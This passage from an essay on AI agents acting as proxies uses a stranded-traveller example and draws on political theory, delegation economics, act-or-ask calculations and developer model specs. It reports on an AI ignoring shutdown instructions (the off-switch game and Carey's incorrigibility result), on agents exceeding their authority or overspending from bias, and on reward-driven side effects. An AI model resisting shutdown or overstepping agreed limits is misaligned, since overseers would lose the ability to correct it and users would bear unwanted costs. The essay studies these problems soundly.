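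Pitkin argues that when a representative and a principal disagree, the representative must explain why, with a good reason based on the principal's own interest. Burke's career suggests that such disagreements can end the relationship. He differed with many of Bristol's merchants over trade with Ireland and other issues, and in 1780 he gave up his seat because he expected to lose it.

Pitkin's test is limited because it applies to a relationship over time. A single purchase can't be a persistent conflict, so the test is little help in judging whether the AI agent acted as a proxy when it bought a train ticket. It would be more useful for judging an AI agent that kept booking trains after the traveller had complained. Pitkin also doesn't claim to settle how much freedom a representative should have. She rules out the extremes, a representative who acts only on explicit instructions and one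 who owes nothing even to campaign promises. She leaves open the positions in between, which include representatives who consult before doing anything new or controversial and others who do what they think their constituents would want until they hear otherwise.

### Lawyers, guardians and healthcare proxies

A self-governing adult can clearly act as someone else's proxy, as lawyers do. Under American professional rules, the client decides the objectives of a case, and the lawyer has considerable freedom to choose the means after consulting the client. A lawyer who thinks of a new question during a cross-examination is still representing the client when asking it.

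A proxy has less of that freedom when the person has explicitly refused than when they have stayed silent. Robert McCoy insisted that he was innocent, but his lawyer told a Louisiana jury that he had killed three people, hoping the admission would save him from the death penalty. In 2018 the US Supreme Court gave McCoy a new trial because the objective of his defence was his to choose. In 2004 the same court had upheld a similar concession by a Florida lawyer whose client neither agreed nor objected when the lawyer explained the plan. The offline traveller is closer to the Florida client, although the Florida lawyer had consulted his client first.

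A guardian is a harder case, because a court normally appoints one for somebody who can't manage their own affairs. An adult with dementia may still have wishes, and their past life suggests others. But suppose a baby inherits a house and the guardian has to decide whether to sell it. The baby has never had a view about property. Pitkin assumes that we can think of the principal as capable of action and judgement, and by that standard the guardian seems to be looking after the baby more than representing it.

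Healthcare proxies come closest to the traveller's AI agent. In his dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making In Robotics*, Millar compares them with machines to which we delegate ethical decisions. He hopes designers can borrow from the norms that bioethics has worked out for people who decide on behalf of patients. The comparison suits the present question because healthcare proxies are supposed to use a great deal of judgement. A daughter acting as her father's proxy, for example, might weigh his remarks about hospitals, his religion and the doctors' prognosis.

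The comparison is weaker in other respects. The daughter has known her father for decades, while the AI agent has only one sentence from a traveller. The traveller will be back online this evening and can say whether the agent was right, but the father may never be able to tell his daughter. Human proxies also understand that they have taken on a role, which lets them put their own preferences aside. These cases refute the general claim that judgement disqualifies a proxy, but someone could accept all of them and still doubt that a machine can be a proxy.

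### The decision to delegate

The simplest defence of an AI agent that uses its judgement is that the traveller decided to let it. An employer who tells an assistant to "sort out my travel" has decided who will choose the train, even without choosing it themselves. On this view, premise 2 overlooks the principal's decision to delegate.

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has developed a version of this idea for elected representatives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. In her "selection model", voters pick someone who already has their own reasons to do what the voters want, which saves the trouble of monitoring and punishing them. Such a representative can "look within" for guidance and still serve the voters well, but has to account for what they do, mostly by explaining their reasons. Someone could likewise choose an AI agent for its habits, but they would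 need to know what those habits are, and a company can replace the underlying model overnight.

A decision to delegate also has limits, and the train ticket falls outside the limits the traveller stated. Arguing that the traveller authorised the purchase by delegating the booking would be circular, because the dispute is about how much they delegated. A broader instruction would help, but it would have limits too, and the same dispute could arise over a purchase outside them.

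Principals also aren't free to hand over every decision. In an opinion, the Ohio Attorney General lists the duties of a state commission's members, such as voting on certificates of environmental compatibility, and stresses that each calls for the member's own judgement or discretion. The usual legal rule is that officials can't delegate such duties unless the law allows it. The public is entitled to the judgement of the person who holds the office, and would not get it if that person let an AI agent decide how to vote.

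### Means and ends

Another reply is that the AI agent chooses only the means, while the traveller sets the ends. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025), a working paper by a computer scientist and a philosopher, describes present AI agents in roughly this way. People supply an end goal and some constraints, and the system works out the sub-goals and plans. A driverless taxi would be useless if its passenger had to specify every turn. The taxi chooses the turns, but they serve the passenger's purpose because the passenger chose the destination.

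This reply works for the lawyer who is due in court. The lawyer wants above all to arrive in time, and the train is a means to that. An assistant who bought the ticket would have used judgement about railways but not about what the lawyer should care about.

The student wants to arrive on time but also to keep enough money for food. When the strike makes it impossible to do both, choosing any transport means ranking one of these ends above the other. The AI agent can't avoid this by deciding only on means, since every remaining means sacrifices something the student wanted. This will happen often, because people usually have several ends and don't rank them until they have to.

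It is also often unclear what counts as a means. For most travellers the flight is a way to get somewhere, but someone on the last day of a fear-of-flying course might care about the flight itself. McCoy's lawyer could see admitting guilt as a means of keeping his client alive, but McCoy wanted the trial to establish his innocence. An AI agent has to work out which parts of an instruction are ends before it can confine itself to means, and it can get that wrong.

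Chai and Railton add that the division holds only "for now". The general idea of agency doesn't require someone else to set an agent's goals, and people and animals revise their own. Chai and Railton also note that fixed responses make an agent less flexible when circumstances change. If developers let AI agents revise their end goals to make them more flexible, one could respond to the strike by deciding that the traveller should stay at home and rest. That might be good advice, but the agent would no longer be pursuing the traveller's end.

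### What the principal would endorse

Perhaps it is enough that the traveller would approve of the train after thinking it over. This would cover cases in which the traveller's ends conflict, because the traveller could weigh them on reflection even without having done so before. It also avoids the problem in Jones's case, since he would endorse a sound financial decision that he could never have made himself.

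However, someone who acts without authority isn't a proxy, even if the person they acted for approves afterwards. If a neighbour found the traveller's bank card and used it to buy the same train ticket, the traveller might be delighted, but the neighbour would still not have been their proxy. Endorsement is a better test of how well a proxy did its job than of whether it was a proxy at all.

There also isn't always a fact about what someone would endorse. Suppose the traveller has no settled view about how to weigh punctuality against money. The traveller may be pleased if the AI agent writes "You'll be there on time" but annoyed if it writes "I've spent 60 euros more than you allowed and can't get a refund", though both messages are true. Reflection might eventually produce a stable answer, but it might equally produce different answers depending on where the traveller started. A proxy that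 says "this is what you would have wanted" is then claiming more than anyone could know, and it would be more honest to say that it had to choose.

The proxy may also have created the approval it relies on. In political theory, *constructivists* hold that people's interests and preferences take shape through being represented, rather than existing ready-made beforehand. Michael Saward, a leading constructivist, describes representatives as making claims about the people they speak for, which an audience may accept or reject. If a politician tells a town for ten years that it is proud and forgotten, its residents may come to agree.

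Something similar could happen on a smaller scale with an AI agent. If it books trains for two years, shows the traveller mostly trains and describes flying as stressful, the traveller may come to prefer trains and sincerely endorse the next train ticket. If the company earned a commission on rail travel, we would hesitate to treat this endorsement as evidence that the agent represents the traveller faithfully. Not all influence is suspect, since a good travel agent also changes people's tastes. The philosopher Thomas Fossen argues that those who are represented can exist beforehand and still be shaped by being represented. But endorsement counts for less when the proxy helped produce it, and for very little when the traveller didn't know about the proxy's influence.

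These replies are stronger together. An AI agent's judgement can reasonably count as the traveller's decision if the traveller gave the agent authority over this kind of choice, the judgement serves ends the traveller already had, and the traveller can still object. The lawyer's train ticket meets these conditions if the instruction was broad enough. If the traveller's own ends don't settle the matter, an AI agent with enough authority may still choose, as a shareholder's proxy may on a motion the shareholder has no opinion about. Without that authority, the incompatibility argument is right about the outcome. Whoever buys the ticket is acting *for* the traveller only in the same sense as the helpful neighbour.

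### Does a machine have any judgement to use?

Some researchers reject the assumption, made so far in this discussion, that an AI agent can exercise judgement. In the Carnegie Council interview, Roff calls AI systems tools, for which the people who build, field and use them are responsible. She compares blaming the system to trying a robot vacuum cleaner for murder because it sucked up the cat. As an example of an acceptable autonomous weapon, she describes one that attacks tanks inside an area that a commander has marked out. The commander has good intelligence about the area and has already judged whether the attack is proportionate. The weapon selects the tank, but the commander makes the judgement that matters legally and morally.

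In 2019, Roff also argued that AI systems don't understand concepts, so a program that sorts cats from dogs has no idea what a cat is. This argument is much less persuasive now that models can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Her claim about responsibility doesn't depend on it, because even a very clever system might still be a tool.

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI ethics and policy in Berlin, reaches a similar conclusion from definitions of agency. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, a keynote at a conference on autonomous agents, Bryson (2026) separates agency in general from legal and moral agency. She holds that anything that brings about change is an agent, including a chemical agent, while a moral agent is one that a society holds responsible for its actions. In her view, the members of a society assign responsibility to one another as peers, and robots are not peers.

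Bryson defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one doesn't micromanage the other and leaves them free to defect. This is close to a description of discretion. Yet if she is right, a traveller can give an AI agent discretion without being able to trust it as they would a human assistant. The traveller instead needs a way to hold the company to account.

Bryson also doubts that chatbots are autonomous. An AI "friend" is largely one model and one set of safety restrictions shared by some two billion people, plus a little memory about each user. She reports a pilot study in which people who could see how a robot chose its behaviour understood it better and thought it less autonomous. A pilot can't establish much, but the result suggests that some of the autonomy we see in machines comes from not knowing how they work.

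If Roff and Bryson are right, an AI agent has only operational autonomy. Premise 3 of the incompatibility argument then fails for machines, because an AI agent has no decisions of its own that could displace the traveller's. But Pitkin's representative must "really act", and a tool doesn't, so the AI agent couldn't be a representative in Pitkin's sense. It could still be a proxy in Thoma's sense, as an extension of some human's agency.

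In her Oxford thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Jen Semler (2025) argues that AI systems could in principle become moral agents, even without consciousness, but that existing ones can't act intentionally because they have no mental states. She considers two accounts of what mental states require. The first asks whether beliefs and desires are a good way to interpret a system's behaviour, and the second whether the system has the right internal representations. She thinks existing systems fail on both. She concludes that it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to them, even if their answers are reliable, because something that should have been an action becomes mere behaviour.

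Her objection matters a great deal for the healthcare proxy but little for most train tickets, because buying one is hardly a moral decision. Thoma could reply that a human is still the one acting, with the machine as an instrument. That is plausible when someone has considered the kind of case at hand, as Roff's commander has, but less so when nobody has.

### Agency by degrees

Other philosophers think the choice between a full moral agent and a mere tool is too crude. Facal (2026) reports in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* that Jeff Sebo distinguished three levels of agency at a symposium. *Minimal agency* is goal-directed behaviour that adapts to its surroundings. *Intentional agency* adds beliefs, desires and intentions. *Rational agency*, which we associate mostly with adult humans, adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons. Sebo would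 ask which capacities matter for the question at hand instead of whether AI systems are "really" agents.

The important capacities for a proxy seem to be working out what the principal wants, planning accordingly, and changing course when the principal objects. Chai and Railton include much of this in their seven dimensions of agency, among them representing the environment and learning from unexpected results. The last dimension is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six without outside control. On this account, a sponge larva that swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef has a little agency. An AI agent that replans a journey has much more, and it doesn't need to be a moral agent to have it.

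Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett for a middle position similar to Köhler's, in which a computer can be an intentional agent without being morally responsible. This seems enough for an AI agent to "act" in a thin version of Pitkin's sense, although Semler would deny that it has intentions at all. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, warns that calling a system's functional independence "moral agency" lets people deflect responsibility. The graded accounts don't have to make that mistake, but a company's lawyers might still use them to deflect responsibility.

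At the same symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that AI systems fall short of agency in the philosophical sense because other people assign their goals. He may be right about agency, but a proxy more or less has to work towards goals that someone else sets. The philosopher Michael Wheeler distinguishes the milder autonomy of systems to which we cede control in some area from full autonomy, which would require a system to form its own life-plan and revise it in light of experience. A travel assistant doesn't need full autonomy, and a traveller might have reason to worry if the assistant had a life-plan of its own.

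Human lawyers have life-plans, and they represent clients by putting their own ends aside at work. So a proxy can be self-governing as long as its own ends don't override the client's. The table applies this to unanticipated situations for each of the four ways of acting for someone. The column on self-government describes people, because nobody has shown that any AI system governs itself.

| The proxy is | Operational autonomy only | Self-government |
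|---|---|---|
| An executor, who carries out the principal's decision | Consistent only until the instructions run out | Consistent only until the instructions run out |
| A delegate, who chooses within limits | Consistent if the mandate covers the new choice | Consistent on the same condition, if the proxy puts its own ends aside |
| A surrogate, who chooses what the principal would have chosen | Consistent if the principal's views point to an answer | Consistent on the same condition, if the proxy puts its own preferences aside |
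| An extension of a human's agency | Consistent, even if the machine has no judgement of its own | Doubtful, since a self-governing proxy also acts as a person in its own right |

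## How much should a proxy decide when its instructions run out?

A proxy can use its own judgement on any choice its mandate covers, so how much it can decide depends largely on how wide the principal makes the mandate. The traveller gave a narrow mandate, to book a refundable flight for under 400 euros, and the strike left no such flight. A mandate of "Get me there" would have allowed the proxy to book the train, but also the 1,900-euro taxi.

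Economists have a standard model of this choice. Bengt Holmström developed it in the late 1970s to study how an organisation should restrict a subordinate who knows more than the boss but wants something slightly different. In the simplest version, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the proxy can see this number, not the principal it acts for. The principal's loss is the square of the distance between the right action and the one the proxy takes, so doubling the miss quadruples the loss. The proxy always aims too high by a fixed amount, b, which economists call its bias. The principal can't pay the proxy to behave differently and can only limit what it may do.

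For the traveller, let 0 stand for spending 400 euros after the strike and 1 for spending 800. The right amount depends on which seats are left, and only the AI agent can see that. A bias of 0.2 means the agent always aims to spend 80 euros too much, perhaps because its maker earns a commission.

If the traveller fixes the amount in advance, the best choice is the midpoint, 600 euros, and the average squared distance from it is 1/12, or 0.083. If the traveller gives the AI agent full discretion instead, the agent misses by exactly b every time, so the loss is b², or 0.040.

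A spending cap does better than either a fixed amount or full discretion. The best cap is 1 − b, here 0.8, or 720 euros. When the right action is below 1 − 2b, the amount the AI agent prefers is under the cap, so it overshoots by b as before. These cases contribute (1 − 2b) × b² to the average loss. When the right action is higher than that, the AI agent spends exactly the cap. The right action is then between b below the cap and b above it, and these cases contribute 2b³/3. The total is b² − 4b³/3, or 0.029. The typical miss (the square root of the average loss) is 115 euros with the fixed amount, 80 with full discretion and 69 with the cap. Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano later showed that a more complicated list of permitted actions would not beat the cap in this version of the model.

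The table shows the effect of changing the bias or the range of possible right actions. Each row uses the best fixed instruction and the best cap for that row.

| Range of right actions | Bias | Loss from a fixed instruction | Loss from full discretion | Loss from capped discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.021 | 0.040 | 0.019 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
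| 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| 0 to 2 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.040 | 0.035 |

Full discretion works equally well however wide the range of possible right actions is, because the proxy can see which one is right. A fixed instruction does much worse as the range widens, so the case for discretion is stronger when the principal can foresee less. A larger bias in the proxy favours tighter limits. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is the midpoint of the range. The proxy always wants to go at least that high, so the cap amounts to a fixed instruction.

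The traveller might prefer to keep the decision and have the AI agent report what it sees, but in this model that works worse than giving the AI agent full discretion. If the traveller believed exact reports, the AI agent would add 80 euros to each. With a bias of 0.2, the most informative report the traveller can believe is whether the right amount is above or below 440 euros. The traveller then picks the middle of the reported range and loses 0.061 on average. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) mentions a related distinction, drawn by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, between formal and real authority. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if a manager still signs off. The model somewhat understates the value of reporting, though, because an AI agent can attach the railway's own price list, which the traveller can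 check.

An AI agent also breaks one of the model's assumptions, because it can see the trains but not how much the traveller minds being late. If its best estimate of the right action has an average squared error of s, full discretion loses b² + s. With a bias of 0.2, the AI agent has to remove nearly half of the traveller's uncertainty before full discretion beats the fixed amount. An AI agent that knows nothing useful about the traveller does worse than the fixed amount if it has any bias.

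### When to ask first

If the traveller can answer, the AI agent can find out what they want before spending anything. Suppose that booking the train is worth +10 if the traveller wants it and −20 if they don't, and that the AI agent estimates a 0.8 probability that they do. Booking at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the AI agent asks first, it books only after a "yes", so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, minus whatever is lost by asking. The AI agent should therefore ask if that loss is below 4.

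Asking interrupts the person, and somebody else may buy the last seat in the meantime. If there is a 50% chance of losing the seat while the AI agent waits, asking is worth 4 before counting any other drawback, which is no better than booking at once.

| Chance that the traveller wants the train | Booking at once | Asking, before its cost | Ask if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
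| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.3 | −11 | 3 | 3 |

Asking is most valuable when booking and doing nothing have equal expected value, which here happens at a probability of two-thirds. The value of asking also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the ticket were refundable and a wrong booking cost only 2, booking at once would be worth 7.6 at a probability of 0.8, and asking would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.4.

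Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, set out this kind of rule in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read emails and could offer to put a meeting in the user's calendar. It estimated how likely the user was to want this, then did nothing if the probability was low, asked the user if it was in the middle, and acted if it was high.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies similar reasoning to whether a machine would let people switch it off. A robot can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, which gives a human the chance to switch it off. If the robot is unsure whether the plan is good, and the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other options and is usually better. The trip is a small example, in which letting the traveller decide is worth 4 more than booking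 at once. The robot has an incentive to wait only while it is uncertain. An AI agent that wrongly believes there is a 99% chance that the traveller wants the train will expect to gain almost nothing by asking. This is a practical concern because, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) notes, current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong.

People also seem to care whether an AI agent asked first, regardless of how things turn out. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, for five everyday tasks. When it wrote and sent an email to a professor, trust fell to 3.10 out of 5 and the wish for approval beforehand reached 4.65. Students did not respond the same way when it checked which file to submit for a grade, a task with higher stakes but easier to verify.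 Some were unhappy that the agent had acted without showing them its plan, even when they rated the result a success. *Assistant or Actor?* calls this "delegation regret". The sample was small, and only one task involved sending anything to another person. But if a traveller feels this way, booking without permission is worth less to them even when the train is the right choice. If the regret subtracts 3, booking at once is worth 1 instead of 4, and asking is worthwhile as long as it subtracts less than 7.

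*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper without experiments, adds monitoring, deferring and deliberately refraining to the options of acting and asking. Its example is a personal assistant that notices an urgent warning at work, a health alert and messages about a school event, all within a short time, and has to judge which of them justify an interruption. For the traveller, the most useful extra option would be holding a seat for a few hours without payment, if the railway allowed it. The AI agent could then wait for an answer without risking the last seat.

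### If the human errs or can't be reached

People sometimes give the wrong answer about their own wishes, especially if they are tired or haven't read the message properly. Suppose the traveller answers wrongly a quarter of the time, whether the right answer is yes or no. Asking is then worth 5 instead of 8. If they answer wrongly a third of the time, asking is worth 4, the same as booking at once.

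This weakens the off-switch result too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot has less reason to defer as the human becomes less reliable. A robot that thinks its human is usually wrong may have no reason to obey a "no". It might be right about its human, but people need an off switch most when the robot's view of them is mistaken. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey showed that a system with a faulty model of what people value can ignore an instruction to shut down. It therefore seems unwise to let an AI agent judge each time whether deferring is worthwhile.

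The offline traveller can't answer. If there were a 10% chance of a reply before the last seat sold, the AI agent could send a message and book the train if it heard nothing. That would be worth 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.4. Sending the message and otherwise doing nothing would be worth only 0.8, so 3.6 of the 4.4 comes from booking the train when no reply arrives.

By this calculation, an AI agent that can't reach the traveller should book the train, since 4 is more than 0. But if the chance that the traveller wants it were 0.6, booking would be worth −2. The lawyer and the student gave the same instruction, so the agent has to choose between 0.8 and 0.6 using whatever else it knows about its user.

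The calculation estimates what would be good for the traveller, but it also ignores the traveller's instruction to spend less than 400 euros. A principal may reasonably want an AI agent to keep to such a limit even when an exception would probably help, because otherwise the agent would follow the limit only when it agreed with it.

### Incomplete contracts

Contracts between people have gaps for much the same reason as instructions to AI agents. Nobody can foresee every situation, and describing all the foreseeable ones would take too long. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) made this comparison in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If somebody puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because doing so doesn't reduce the reward. A human worker would walk around the vase even if their contract didn't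 mention it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the law and social norms that surround a human contract. Courts read unstated terms into agreements, and people learn what an instruction is supposed to include from custom and each other's disapproval. They argue that developers should expect any goal they write to be incomplete and build systems that can learn how a community would fill the gaps. For the traveller, shared norms clearly rule out the 1,900-euro taxi, but they help less with the train, since reasonable people would disagree about whether "under 400 euros" has an unstated exception for strikes.

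Another answer economists give to incomplete contracts is to settle in advance who decides when a gap appears. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart called the right to make those decisions "residual control". A traveller who wants to keep this right can tell the AI agent to stop whenever the instruction no longer fits. But that leaves them stranded if they are offline, so they might instead give the right to a friend or colleague who can be reached.

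The company that trains a model also partly controls what the model does when its instructions run out. Park studied this in 20 business scenarios where models only recommended one of two options, testing whether legitimate changes in the circumstances would reverse the recommendation. A version of Meta's Llama with alignment training, which teaches a model its developer's chosen values, was much less able to reverse its recommendation than the same model before that training. On Park's measure, reversing a recommendation that a model gives 99% of the time takes about three times as large a shift as reversing one it gives 90% of the time. Some of this rigidity is deliberate, since a model that abandons its safety rules under pressure would be dangerous. But customers may therefore be unable to correct a model's bias by writing better instructions.

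### A goal as evidence

A system could also treat its stated goal as a clue to what the principal wanted when they wrote it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. They assume that the designer chose a goal that would produce good behaviour in the situations the designer was thinking about. The system then works backwards from the stated goal to the goals the designer might really have had:

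P(true | stated, M) ∝ P(true) × exp(β × V) / Z

Here M is the set of situations the designer considered, and P(true) is how probable a possible true goal was before the designer stated anything. V is how well a system would do in M, judged by that true goal, if it pursued the stated one. β measures how good the designer is at choosing goals. Z adds up the same exponential for every goal the designer could have stated, so that the probabilities of stating each of them add up to 1. (The researchers call the stated goal a "proxy reward", which is the statisticians' sense of "proxy".)

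The main example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer imagines maps with dirt paths and grass, and writes a goal that favours the paths. The robot then has to cross a map that also contains lava. The goal includes no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may walk straight in.

Inverse reward design avoids this because M contained no lava, so V is the same whether the designer would have considered lava deadly, harmless or valuable. The stated goal is therefore strong evidence about grass but none about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

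Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. If it thinks lava is as likely to be good as bad, the two possibilities cancel out on average, and it may still take the shortcut. The researchers therefore made the robot risk-averse. It now judges a route by how badly it could turn out under the goals the designer might have had, so it goes around the lava.

The same approach explains quite well what went wrong with the traveller's instruction. The traveller was thinking about days when planes fly, and on those days "a refundable flight for under 400 euros" suits the lawyer and the student equally well. The instruction therefore gives the AI agent almost no evidence about which of them it is working for. If the agent thought beforehand that there was a 70% chance it was working for the lawyer, it should still think so after reading the instruction.

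However, caution is harder to apply here than in the lava example. The robot has a safe detour over terrain its designer had thought about, but the traveller's instruction covers neither a non-refundable train nor a missed appointment, so a risk-averse AI agent has no familiar option to fall back on. If it avoided everything the traveller hadn't mentioned, it would never buy the train ticket for the lawyer either.

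### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Developers have to give their models some general instruction for such gaps. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for cases their instructions don't cover, but must still respect what people intend and accept their oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work within both.

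*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model which follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate". But OpenAI warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants puts its own judgement in place of theirs. It says the model should help people think about what they might want on reflection, without treating its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". This rules out much of what a surrogate does, since a surrogate acts on such a prediction. According to Mowshowitz, the model should check with the user if it expects them to regret a request, or if there is a new opportunity they might want, such as the train.

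An earlier version (OpenAI, 2025) described in more detail how a user and a model should agree on a "scope of autonomy". The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend and when it must stop to ask. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model proposes a total budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours before booking anything. The model must keep to the agreed scope, even if going beyond it "seems to be in the user's best interest". Under that rule, an AI agent with an agreed limit of 400 euros could not buy the train ticket and would have to leave a message. Mowshowitz considers the new version similar in philosophy and practice, although OpenAI now lets users override its rule on limiting side effects.

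In the 2025 version, OpenAI also warned that too many requests for approval can lead users to rubber-stamp them. It therefore told the model to assume, where instructions were unclear, that a user has roughly the preferences of an average, reasonable person. This assumption is sensible when choosing between two morning flights. It is riskier for the stranded traveller, because an average of the lawyer and the student describes neither of them. OpenAI also told the model to look for choices that would be acceptable in all plausible cases, such as archiving old emails instead of deleting them.

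Anthropic takes a somewhat different approach in the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. It generally prefers cultivating good values and judgement to imposing strict rules, but keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for the most serious harms. Claude should consider the goal behind a request and interpret it neither too literally nor too liberally. In one example, a business has told Claude to reply only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. Claude has to consider whether the business wanted English specifically, or wanted formality and hadn't considered French speakers. If it can't tell, it might reply formally in both languages.

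Anthropic acknowledges that waiting for a human during a long task can waste a lot of time. It wants Claude to look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or to make choices that people can easily see and reverse. It says the best time to pause is usually just before a potentially destructive action. This is close to the act-or-ask calculation, in which asking becomes more valuable as a mistake becomes more harmful. A non-refundable ticket that exceeds the traveller's limit would probably be a reason to pause, but Anthropic leaves more of that decision to the model's judgement than OpenAI's 2025 rule did.

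The two companies give different reasons. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success is objective, but can't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values. Published rules let people see whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy, and argue about the policy. They are also easier to test, and Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a set of tests for this purpose in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. Anthropic accepts that rules are more predictable but worries about unforeseen situations. It also thinks that training on narrow rules can have unintended effects. A model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

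OpenAI and Anthropic differ in emphasis. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's focus on character and thinks the gap has widened, but OpenAI also says that explicit rules can't capture everything that matters. In the delegation model's terms, OpenAI relies more on setting the cap and Anthropic more on reducing the bias. Reducing the bias helps more if it works. A proxy with a bias of 0.1 and no cap loses 0.010, while one with a bias of 0.2 and the best cap loses 0.029.

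But a developer can't be sure that the training worked. Suppose it sets a cap of 0.8 because it believes the bias is 0.2, when the bias is really 0.5. The loss is then 0.119, which is bad but less than half of the 0.250 that full discretion would cost. This is a strong reason to keep firm limits even for a model whose judgement seems good. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports OpenAI's own admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. (Tests of AI agents also show that they sometimes exceed their authority.)

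### Different limits for different tasks

Giving an AI agent the same discretion in every task would restrict it too much in some and too little in others. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on research about human organisations to argue that oversight should depend on the task. They list eleven relevant characteristics, including how uncertain a task is, whether anyone can verify the result, whether its effects are reversible and how far success is a matter of taste. Sending an email, unlike drafting one, is irreversible. A mathematical proof is easy to verify, so the person delegating it needs little trust in whoever does the work. A logo is a matter of taste, so it needs repeated feedback from a human.

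These characteristics can conflict. Under the delegation model, a proxy should have more discretion when the principal is uncertain, but under the act-or-ask calculation it should have less when a mistake is irreversible. Both conditions apply to buying the train ticket. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that in highly uncertain situations, people should step in when a particular problem arises rather than at checkpoints fixed in advance. That suits a strike better than a rule to ask after every third step, provided the AI agent recognises the problem and someone is available.

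An AI agent trained to follow instructions may find it difficult to recognise the problem. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term *zone of indifference* from management research for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking them over. They write that in current AI systems, this zone covers nearly everything that doesn't break a hard safety rule. They want developers to add "dynamic cognitive friction", so that an AI agent notices when a permitted request is ambiguous enough that it should challenge the request or ask a human. An AI agent that warns the traveller, before they go offline, that a 400-euro limit may be too low if there is a strike would prevent most of the trouble.

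The problem grows when AI agents delegate to one another, because small misunderstandings can pass down the chain unquestioned. Suppose the traveller's AI agent hires a booking agent, which hires a third agent to buy the ticket, and each aims 0.1 higher than whoever gave it the task, for a combined bias of 0.3. If all three have full discretion, the traveller loses 0.090, more than the 0.083 lost with a fixed amount. OpenAI's 2025 rules required every AI agent in such a chain to work within the scope the user had agreed. If all three must keep to a cap of 0.7, or 680 euros, the loss falls to 0.054.

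## How closely do AI systems match the decisions people would make?

The act-or-ask calculation implies that an AI agent that can't reach the traveller should buy the train ticket if there is an 80% chance that the traveller wants it, but not if the chance is 60%. That probability was given in the calculation, but a real AI agent has to estimate it. Researchers can test such estimates by comparing them with what people say they would choose.

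People have to answer before they see the AI's prediction, because it might influence them. The test also needs a simple baseline, such as predicting the most popular choice for everyone. Suppose a strike strands 100 travellers, of whom 70 would want a train ticket and 30 would rather keep their money. An AI agent that buys tickets for all of them is right 70% of the time, but it is wrong about everyone in the minority.

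Another AI agent might judge correctly for 50 of the 70 travellers who want a ticket and 20 of the 30 who don't. It is also right 70% of the time, but it is much more useful. If a wanted ticket is worth +10 and an unwanted one −20, as before, buying for everyone averages 1 per traveller. This agent buys 60 tickets, ten of them unwanted, and averages 3.

People also don't always give the same answer twice. If the travellers repeated only 80% of their answers when asked again two weeks later, it would be unfair to expect a machine to score 100%. Researchers therefore often divide a system's accuracy by people's own consistency, which *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls normalised accuracy. This can be misleading, because the AI agent that buys a ticket for everyone now scores 70/80, or 88%, without using any information about individual travellers.

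An AI system can match a person's answers more often than the person would when asked again. Someone who gives their settled view on a yes-or-no question 90% of the time will give the same answer twice only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A system that always gave the settled view would match 90% of their answers.

### How well relatives predict patients' choices

Doctors have dealt with this problem for decades. When a patient can't make decisions, most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, usually a relative, who is supposed to use substituted judgement. Nobody can ask an unconscious patient whether the surrogate was right, so researchers use hypothetical cases. For example, they might ask a person, "If a stroke had left you in a coma and on a ventilator, would you want doctors to restart your heart?" and separately ask that person's surrogate to predict the answer.

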